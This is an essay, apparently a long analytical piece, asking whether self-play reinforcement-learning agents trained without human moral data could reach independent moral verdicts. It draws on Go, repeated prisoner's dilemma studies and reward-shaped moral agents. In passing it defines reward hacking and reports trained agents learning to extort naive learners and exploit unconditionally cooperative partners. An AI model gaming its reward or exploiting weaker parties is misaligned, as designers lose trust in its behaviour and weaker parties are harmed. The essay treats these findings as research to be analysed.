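# Whether self-play agents trained without human moral data could be independent moral reasoners

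## What an independent moral reasoner would be, and why self-play is a candidate

Self-play trains artificial agents by having them play against copies of themselves or other learning agents, without human examples. It is best known for programs that play chess and Go better than any person. Some people hope it could also provide a second opinion on ethics. Agents that had never encountered human moral writing, and had learned only by dealing with one another, might arrive at moral views that were not derived from ours, and people could then compare the two. A few writers would also use artificial agents to test philosophical theories of what morality is. But agreement between the two sets of views is informative only if they did not come from the same source, so we first need to settle what independence would require.

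### Witnesses who share a source

Suppose two neighbours each tell a woman that the bridge into town is closed, and she then learns that both read it in the same newspaper and neither has been near the river. A second report would normally make her more confident, but this one adds almost nothing, because if the newspaper had made a mistake, both neighbours would still have told her the same thing.

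The newspaper is a *hidden common cause*, an unnoticed shared source that makes witnesses agree whether or not what they say is true. If both neighbours had instead walked to the river and seen the barrier, their reports would still share a cause, the closed bridge. We want witnesses to share this kind of cause, because they would have reported something different had the bridge been open.

Most people agree that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. We may agree because it is true, but we also share an evolutionary history and learn our ethics from parents and books that teach much the same things. One more person's agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence. An *independent moral reasoner* would be one whose moral verdicts, if they matched ours, would not match merely because both came from the same source.

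Independence alone does not make an agent's moral verdicts worth consulting. A coin toss is independent of the human moral tradition, but it has no bearing on whether euthanasia is permissible. The verdicts also have to depend in some way on what is actually right, and philosophers disagree about what that involves. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, so a realist would want the agents to detect those truths somehow. *Constructivism* is the view that moral truths depend on what agents would agree to, or be committed to, under suitable conditions. A constructivist might see the agents more as additional parties to the agreement than as witnesses to a fact. On either view, the agents would contribute nothing new if they copied their verdicts from humans.

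Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, clearly fail the independence condition. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, and their developers then usually adjust them using human judgements of their answers. A model that condemns torture, for example, has been trained on many thousands of human condemnations of it.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make this complaint more generally, using physics as their example. An agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one that learned from the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. Without some way to test inherited assumptions against the world, they argue, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A moral example would be a model that learned from the writings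 of a slave-owning society. It would probably have found slavery acceptable, but its agreement would not have been evidence that the slave-owners were right.

### Learning from reward

The alternative is to leave out the human text and let agents learn from the consequences of their actions. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more *reward*, which is only a number it receives after acting, with no explanation. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn at once in a shared environment and affect one another's rewards. The agents that train together in one run are a *population*.

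The prisoner's dilemma, a very small game, is enough to show how this works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In the one-shot version, they play once and never meet again. The payoffs here come from *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), which used them to train agents on a repeated version of the game.

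| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 for the player, 2 for the other | −2 for the player, 4 for the other |
| **Player defects** | 4 for the player, −2 for the other | 0 for the player, 0 for the other |

In effect, each player can give up 2 so that the other gains 4. Both end up with 2 if they both do this, and with nothing if neither does. But each player does better by defecting, or keeping the 2, whatever the other does. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 2, a temptation Baker calls greed. Defecting against a defector earns 0 instead of −2, a temptation Baker calls fear. The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of the standard two-player dilemmas because it contains both.

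If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, a learning agent earns 4*p* on average by defecting and 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2, by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better by exactly 2 at every value of *p*. Two agents that begin by choosing at random will each find that defecting has earned 2 on average and cooperating has earned 0, so both will defect more often. As they do, both actions earn less, but defecting still earns 2 more than cooperating, so nothing in the one-shot game moves the agents back toward cooperation.

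They settle at an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by defecting. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone is selfish than when everyone cooperates. Baker notes that agents that learn against each other often end in mutual defection, even when they play many rounds and cooperative equilibria exist.

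A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that the members of a group maintain by how they react to conformity and violation, which makes it more than an equilibrium. The one-shot game can't have norms, because the players never get a chance to react. If the same players meet repeatedly, one of them can refuse to cooperate with someone who defected earlier. That refusal can work as a *sanction*, a reward or punishment that one agent gives another in response to its behaviour. A group whose members reliably respond this way may sustain a norm of cooperating. A norm doesn't have to be good, and groups have maintained cruel ones by the same means.

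Little of the game's moral vocabulary reaches the agents. The researchers label the two available actions "cooperate" and "defect", but an agent only selects one of them and receives a number.

### Board games without human teachers

The main reason to take this idea seriously is that self-play has succeeded in Go, a board game far more complex than two-by-two tables. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that Go is so subtle that no scientist managed to write down successful rules of thumb for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion, began by imitating human games. In October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a successor that had seen no human games.

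Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure. A neural network with random initial settings takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate *v* of who will win. Before each move the program runs a search, playing out 1,600 simulated continuations with the network as a guide. The search yields improved move probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from those. When the game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules of Go, and the result *z* is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

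*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The third discourages extreme parameter values. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which makes the next games better, and the cycle repeats. The only outside judgement of good and bad play in this loop is *z*, which comes from the rules.

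After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A more relevant experiment in the same paper showed that its strength did not come from playing like humans. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one but played worse, and the self-taught network was beating it within a day of starting to train.

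Yet AlphaGo Zero partly converged on human play. During training it discovered standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, then later moved on to previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate training run for each game and no knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and then lost none of 100 match games against it. The paper also reports that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played them frequently in training. Each of these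 openings appears in more than 100,000 games in an online database.

This last result is a very clear case of an independent witness. Every master had studied the games of earlier masters, so a chess player might reasonably have wondered whether those openings were good or merely fashionable. AlphaZero had studied no human games, so it could not have copied the fashion. It did share the rules of chess with the masters, but those rules are what make an opening good or bad, so its agreement with the masters is evidence that the openings are good. People who hope for independent moral reasoners are hoping for the same result with moral principles in place of openings.

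### The era of experience

These results are nearly a decade old, and the field has spent much of the time since then on models that learn from human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for a return to learning from experience. They contend that human data is running out as a source of progress and that it limits what agents can do, since an agent rewarded according to a human rater's opinion cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They want agents to learn over long stretches of their own experience from what they call *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment and not from a person's advance judgement. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's might be exam results.

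One of their examples, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, falls between board games and the open world. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The proving system serves the same purpose as the rules of Go because it mechanically determines whether a proof is valid.

The programme gained a well-funded company in 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver launched in London after leaving DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion that April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, and they introduce it by asking what it means to build a mind that is not a copy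 of ours. Their announcement is a fair guide to the company's ambition, but as an investors' statement it is poor evidence of what the company will achieve.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes the lab's goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". In a talk in July 2026, Sutton argued that researchers should stop building human discoveries into agents and let the agents discover things for themselves, from actions, observations and reward alone. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report of the talk, adds that the agent he proposes would also set its own sub-problems. Sutton conceded that nobody can build such an agent yet.

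None of this is a programme for ethics, and Silver and Sutton's examples come from health, education and science. Silver comes closest to the moral question in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, where he says that developing agents inside simulations will let researchers see how an agent behaves towards others, including lesser intelligences. That would certainly be useful for safety. Treating the resulting behaviour as evidence of how one *ought* to behave towards lesser intelligences is a much larger step, and the success in Go supports it less than it might seem to.

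### Why ethics is not like Go

The rules of Go define winning. All players accept them, and a computer can apply them to a final position without judgement, so AlphaGo Zero only had to learn how to win. Ethics has no agreed rules for scoring an act. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and Kantians deny it. Since a reinforcement learner needs a reward before it can learn anything, someone has to choose one for ethics.

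Proponents of self-play are fairly open about the fact that people set the goals. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) quotes Silver as saying that such a system learns from first principles "how to achieve the goals we set it". Silver and Sutton acknowledge that games had single, precisely defined rewards, while reality offers many ill-defined ones. The difficulty already arises in ordinary office work. *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out tasks in digital workspaces, observes that these workspaces have no automatic way to judge whether an action met the task's true objectives.

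Even when the reward is grounded in the environment, someone still has to choose which signal to use. Silver and Sutton list dozens that could serve, among them profit, power, likes, hunger, and pleasure and pain. These are all real quantities, but measuring them does not show which one an agent ought to increase. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user decide. A person states a goal, the system assembles a reward from suitable signals, and the person's feedback corrects it over time. This seems sensible for an assistant, but it would be a serious defect in an independent moral reasoner, because human judgement would direct the whole process. They make a related point in a footnote, that a dog learns entirely from experience but human interaction is part of that experience. A well-trained dog therefore gets its idea of good behaviour mostly from its owner, even though it learns only from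 experience.

A defender of self-play can reply that we should reward agents only for getting something simple, such as food or points, and see whether fairness or promise-keeping appears anyway. This is a better proposal, because it avoids writing the answer directly into the reward. But a person still chooses the payoffs, and these can determine what the agents learn. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, agents learn to defect. If we subtract 3 from the payoff of anyone who defects, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does (2 against 1, or −2 against −3), so the same agents with the same learning rule will learn to cooperate. It would be strange to say that the first population had discovered that selfishness is right and the second that it is wrong, since each only learned what its payoffs favoured.

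Self-play might still teach us something about conditional questions, such as which rules will hold up against cheats if a group wants to share a resource without exhausting it. This resembles asking which opening wins at chess, and agents that never studied human institutions could be informative about it. Many moral questions have a part like this. The remaining part is whether the group's aim is a good one and whose interests should count in it. Independent evidence would be most welcome on that part, but the comparison with chess doesn't help with it.

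The lack of a scoreboard causes a second problem once training is over. When AlphaGo played its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, human observers at first took it for a mistake. AlphaZero would sometimes give up four pawns in a row for a better position, which Silver called "unthinkable according to the norms of chess". In both cases, people could settle their doubts by waiting to see who won. But if a population of agents settles on a moral principle that most people find repugnant, it could be a discovery or an artefact of a badly built environment, and no later result will show which. Researchers would probably try to fix the environment. If they do that whenever the agents disagree with them, and stop when the agents agree, the eventual agreement is very little evidence that the agents' principles are right.

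The main objection to treating self-play agents as independent moral reasoners is that even without human moral writing in the training data, our values can still reach them through the *designers' choices*. These are everything people fix before and after training: the environment, the reward, the training partners and the evaluation. Designers who already value cooperation may build environments that reward it, and then recognise as "fairness" whatever most resembles their own idea of it. In that case, the designers are a hidden common cause of the agents' agreement with us.

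## How self-interested agents come to cooperate in training

When the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma many times, each can base its next move on what the other has just done. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even if both agents care only about their own reward. But it is hard to get learning agents to reach that equilibrium, and researchers have mostly done so by changing how the agents learn or which agents they play against.

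### Why two learners usually defect

In the table above, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 2 and raises the other player's by 4. If the game continues for many rounds, players can use *tit-for-tat*, a well-known strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates loses 2 now and gains 4 in the next round. If a reward in the next round counts for only a fraction δ of the same reward today, cooperating is worthwhile as long as 4δ is greater than 2, which means δ is above one half. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium, and each earns 2 a round.

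Most partners are less responsive than tit-for-tat. Let *r* be the amount by which cooperating now raises the chance that the partner cooperates next round. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a partner that ignores the other player's moves. Cooperating earns more reward than defecting only if 4δ*r* is greater than 2, so if δ is 0.9, *r* has to be above about 0.56. Untrained agents act more or less at random, which puts their *r* close to 0. Each therefore earns more by defecting, as in the one-shot game, and both soon learn to defect all the time.

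An agent could in principle teach its partner to cooperate more by repaying cooperation. But Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the usual reinforcement learning methods treat the other agent as a static part of the environment, so a learner ignores how its behaviour affects what the other will learn.

Baker's experiments are consistent with this account. Each game had a one-in-ten chance of ending after every round, equivalent to a δ of 0.9, and the selfish agents still converged on constant defection. Baker also notes that a learner does come to cooperate when it faces a fixed tit-for-tat player. Evidently, selfish agents can learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, but neither agent does so when both are just starting to learn.

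### The folk theorem

Even if learners reliably escaped mutual defection, we couldn't predict from the payoffs alone what they would do instead, because the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For two players, any achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it and both players are patient enough.

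In our game that minimum is 0, because a player who always defects gets at least 0, and the other player can hold them to 0 by always defecting too. So the players can sustain almost any repeating pattern that gives both of them an average above 0. They follow the pattern until one of them departs from it, and from then on both defect.

Some of these patterns are quite unfair. One player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third round. Over three rounds, the first earns 2, 2 and −2, an average of about 0.67, and the second earns 2, 2 and 4, an average of about 2.67. The first player accepts this because any protest would leave it with nothing. For patient players, this arrangement is as much an equilibrium as equal cooperation.

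The payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma rule out very few outcomes, which weakens the comparison with chess, where the rules make some openings better than others. If a population settles on equal cooperation, the cause must include something besides the payoffs, perhaps the initial policies, the learning rule or the training partners, all of which people choose.

The theorem also holds only if the game has no known last round. If both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 100. Since they will both defect then anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument works all the way back to round 1. People don't usually behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except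 in the last few rounds.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to learning agents

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the repeated game by holding a tournament for computer programs submitted by game theorists. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat scored highest. It then won a second tournament against a field of 63, even though all the entrants had seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other programs can easily predict it.

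Later work has made tit-for-tat look less special. It finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication of Axelrod's set-up some twenty years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a strategy's success depends on which other strategies are present. One winner of the later tournaments was designed on the guess that few other entrants would cooperate unconditionally, and it won only because that guess was right. The starting mix also mattered when Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population in which strategies spread according to their scores. Most runs ended in constant defection, but when the starting population included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it eventually took over.

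People wrote the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, so the tournaments couldn't show whether agents would find such strategies for themselves. The tournaments also treated cooperation as a single move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied *sequential social dilemmas*, games in which agents have to learn a whole course of behaviour. In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and either can temporarily remove the other from the game by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing itself earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often in worlds with few apples and less in worlds with plenty.

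In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and get a larger reward if both are nearby at the capture. Increasing the bonus for hunting together produced more cooperation. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the harder skill in Gathering is aiming at a moving rival, while in Wolfpack it is coordinating with a partner. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games, the opposite of the folk theorem's link between patience and cooperation. In Gathering this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. A technical setting such as network size can therefore affect how cooperative a population appears.

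### Taking the other agent's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues wanted to make reciprocity emerge from self-interest. Their method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), changes what an agent tries to maximise. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ¹ to increase its expected reward *V*¹(θ¹, θ²), taking the other agent's parameters θ² as given. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

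*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∂*V*²(θ¹, θ²)/∂θ²

Here Δθ² is the next learning step the other agent would take to increase its own reward *V*², and η is the size of that step. Because Δθ² depends on θ¹, the LOLA agent can influence what the other agent learns by changing its own behaviour. This gives it a reason to raise its own *r*, because repaying cooperation teaches the other agent to cooperate.

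Foerster and colleagues tested this on a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. These are the payoffs in our table, halved and then lowered by 2, which leaves the dilemma unchanged. Across 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, which is almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat in 81% of runs. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more.

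### Extortion

That unequal result is a mild case of *extortion*. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs by following a simple rule based only on the previous round.

With the payoffs in our table, one such rule is to cooperate three times out of four after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other player has defected. If the other player cooperates in a fraction *y* of the rounds, the extortioner will cooperate in about 0.75*y* of them. The other player then averages 4 × 0.75*y* − 2*y*, or *y*, and the extortioner averages 4*y* − 2 × 0.75*y*, or 2.5*y*. The other player does best by cooperating every time, but the extortioner earns two and a half times as much however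 often the other player cooperates.

If two players both follow this extortionate rule, each returns only three quarters of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dwindles and both end up with 0. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies are unstable in evolving populations, and this outcome helps explain why. Each player would earn more by cooperating more often, which is always the best reply to an extortioner, so both have a reason to become more generous if they can learn.

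Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that extortion leads to cooperation among learning-aware agents, which can observe and influence each other's learning. These agents first learned to extort ordinary, short-sighted learners, called naive learners. When two learning-aware agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, their policies became cooperative. A group containing both kinds of agent reached cooperation, whereas a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. The naive learners were essential because extorting them drew the learning-aware agents away from constant defection.

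### Cooperation from varied partners

With these methods, researchers had to either build in assumptions about how the other agent learns or divide the population into naive and sophisticated learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that neither is necessary. Their agents use fairly standard reinforcement learning, and the main change is who they play against.

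The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in our table halved, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 a round. Each game lasts 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consists of five probabilities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agent is not told which kind of partner it has and must work this out from the partner's moves. Its network can use the whole history of the game so far.

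Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method in which an agent estimates how much reward to expect and then makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which the researchers introduced, first trains a network to predict how games unfold, including the agent's own moves. Before acting, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value *Q* of each action *a* given the history *x*. It then chooses actions with probability

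π(*a* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *x*) · exp(β*Q*(*x*, *a*))

where *p* is the network's prediction of what the agent would do anyway and β controls how strongly the estimated values shift it. The agent retrains the network on the resulting games and repeats the process. The researchers repeated this mixed training with 10 random seeds, meaning 10 different sets of random starting conditions. Agents trained with either algorithm converged to cooperation with each other.

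To find out why, the researchers separated the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. Since the best reply depends on the strategy, the agent learned to identify its partner and adapt during the game. It does this by using the history of moves, without changing its network parameters, an ability known as *in-context learning*.

A partner can take advantage of an agent that adapts well. The researchers froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, behaving so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unfavourable terms. The extortioner earned about 0.9 with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with the 1 it would have got from full mutual cooperation.

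Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Both were still adaptive, so they pushed each other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced this change from one game to the next. The pair trained with PPI became cooperative. The pairs trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

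When agents train with the full mixture of partners, the fixed strategies keep them adaptive, being adaptive makes them open to extortion, and extorting each other leads them to cooperate. The researchers saw traces of this partway through training, when agents of both types opened their games by trying to extort other learners, and cooperation increased as the game went on.

Two *ablations*, experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether the result still occurs, support this explanation. In the first, agents received a label identifying their partner, which gave the five numbers of a fixed partner or was blank for a learner. These agents ended in mutual defection. With labels, an agent no longer has to learn about its partner through interaction, and it can probably learn to treat other learners as a separate case. In the second, agents met only other learners and also ended in mutual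 defection.

The learners-only ablation is harder to interpret for PPI because it removed two sources of variety at once. PPI agents normally begin with a network trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, and the researchers replaced these games with sequences of random moves. A2C has no such pretraining and gave the same result, which makes the conclusion more secure. The cooperation may also depend partly on the agents' limited ability to exploit the end of a game. In theory, perfectly rational players would defect throughout a game of exactly 100 rounds, but Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds is enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs.

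### Training partners as a design choice

The agents in this experiment read no moral text, and each earned reward only for its own points. Other methods reward agents for helping each other, for example by giving them a share of one another's rewards. Because these agents had neither influence, the result is good evidence that cooperation can arise among learners without any human example of it.

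But the ablations also show how much depended on the designers. With the same payoffs and learning algorithms, the agents cooperated or defected depending on which partners they met and whether they knew who those partners were. If cooperation counts as the population's judgment about how to behave, the researchers could reverse that judgment by changing the list of partners. Self-play in the strictest sense, with learners facing only other learners, produced mutual defection, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed only self-play to learn Go.

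A defender might reply that random strategies are about as neutral as partners can be, since they contain no preference for cooperation. Any realistic world also includes a variety of characters, so perhaps the mixed population is more natural than the population of learners. I think this is partly right, but in realistic settings people also often know a good deal about the person they are dealing with, and the agents defected when they had that kind of information.

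Weis and colleagues also chose the training partners to achieve cooperation, knowing from earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues that mixed groups could produce it. Foerster and colleagues were similarly open about wanting cooperation, warning that artificial agents without reciprocity would lead to disaster. These are sensible goals for engineers. But because people who already valued cooperation searched for conditions under which it would appear, its appearance is weaker evidence that cooperation is right.

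### What kind of norm the agents learn

The cooperation that emerges has rather little moral content, but it probably qualifies as a norm in the sense defined earlier. If an agent defects, its partner is likely to stop cooperating, which helps sustain the cooperation.

The cooperation that agents learn is conditional. The best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to defect in every round, which earns 4 instead of 2 with the payoffs in our table. Training against fixed strategies therefore rewards agents for spotting such partners and exploiting them. In the mixed population, agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Most people would think it worse to cheat someone who is always kind than someone who would cheat them back, but the agents learn to exploit partners that always cooperate and to cooperate with those that retaliate.

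The agents' reasons for cooperating, so far as they have any, are also strategic. David Hume described two farmers who would both gain by helping with each other's harvest, but who each work alone. "I have no kindness for you", one of them says, and he expects none in return. If the farmers met every year, they might learn to help each other without becoming any kinder. The agents learn to cooperate in a similar way, and they would stop if cooperating no longer increased their rewards.

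The norm also holds between players with the same payoffs and the same power to retaliate. A partner that cannot respond has an *r* of 0, so a self-interested learner does best by defecting against it. This would leave out infants, most animals and people not yet born. Even a partner that can respond may get poor terms if it is less sophisticated. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained in a mixed group cooperated with each other but continued to extort the naive learners.

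Finally, a two-player game has no bystanders whom the players' cooperation could harm. Two companies that keep their prices high by punishing any price cut also follow a conditional norm of cooperation, and their customers pay more as a result. An agent could not learn from the repeated prisoner's dilemma to distinguish that arrangement from two neighbours helping each other with the harvest.

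## Values that enter through the reward

Many researchers have obtained cooperation by changing what agents are rewarded for, which lets human values in much more directly than the choice of training partners does. These rewards vary in how much moral content they carry. Agents rewarded for fairness can be expected to act fairly, so moral-looking behaviour is stronger evidence of independent moral reasoning the less the reward had to do with morality.

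### Rewards that encode a moral theory

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained agents on rewards modelled on utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in our earlier table halved and then raised by 2. A Selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, and a Utilitarian agent's was the sum of both players' payoffs. An Equality agent's reward was 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two payoffs to their sum. A Kindness agent received a reward of 5 each time it cooperated.

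| Outcome of the round | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **Agent cooperates, other defects** | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| **Agent defects, other cooperates** | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A Selfish agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A Utilitarian agent earns 1 more by cooperating, so it no longer faces a dilemma. The Kindness agent's reward does not depend on the payoffs, and it would learn to cooperate in any game where the designers had labelled one action "cooperate". A Deontological agent loses 5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round and otherwise earns 0.

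Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. The Utilitarian, Deontological and Kindness agents always ended up cooperating with one another, and the Selfish agent exploited all three in every run. The Deontological agent could have defected against the Selfish agent without penalty, but it still cooperated. Two Equality agents defected against each other in half of the runs. Mutual defection gives both agents equal payoffs, just as mutual cooperation does, so their reward gave them little incentive to change, although with longer training they slowly moved to cooperation.

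Tennant and colleagues wanted to know how such agents would do when interacting with agents of other kinds, and the exploitation helps answer that question. But the cooperation of the Utilitarian and Kindness agents isn't evidence for utilitarianism or kindness, because we could have predicted it from the table. The researchers say they defined the norm-based agents in a way that promoted prosocial behaviour.

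A more sophisticated moral reward would probably involve more human judgement. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that the reward has to match the agent's obligations as a "moral judge" understands them. Hand-written rewards are open to *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects the reward without doing what the designers intended. The paper therefore suggests learning the reward from human feedback, which would make the agent's verdicts depend even more directly on ours.

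### Rewards for fairness and altruism

Other designers give agents a *social preference*, a term in the reward that depends on how the other agents are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took theirs from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had proposed it in 1999 as a model of human behaviour. With *N* players, player *i*'s reward becomes

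*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where *r*ᵢ is what the player has earned and the sums run over all the other players *j*. The first penalty applies when others have more than the player, and Hughes and colleagues loosely call it envy. The second applies when the player has more than others, and they call it guilt. Because agents collect rewards at different times, the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

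The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and an area that agents strip bare never recovers. Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents found a solution in which two of them did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, though the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

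Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Suppose an agent has 4 apples and the other four agents have 6 each. The envy penalty is then 5/4 × 8, or 10. If the agent has 6 and the others have 4 each, the guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 8, or 0.1. Being two apples behind is penalized a hundred times as heavily as being two apples ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but few people would defend this ratio as a principle of fairness. Hughes and colleagues used it because it produced cooperation.

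The agents also played a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of its own stock to give to another. Agents with a selfish reward kept their apples, whereas guilty agents gave some away even though this could only reduce their own supply. Most people also give something, usually between 10% and 50%. Economists devised the reward formula to explain how people behave in games like this, and the designers copied it, so the similarity between the agents and people is not independent evidence in favor of generosity.

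Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in a single formula. For two agents it is

*u* = (*a* · *R*ₛₑₗf^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *R*ₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the two *R*s are the rewards that each agent goes on to collect, *a* is the weight on the agent's own, and a lower ρ penalises unequal rewards more heavily. Suppose an agent can keep 10 apples, split them equally or give them all away, and *a* is 0.3. If ρ is 1, these options are worth 3, 5 and 7, so the agent does best by giving everything away. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 0.02, 5 and 1.7, so it does best by splitting equally. Changing one number has turned an ideal of self-sacrifice into an ideal of equality.

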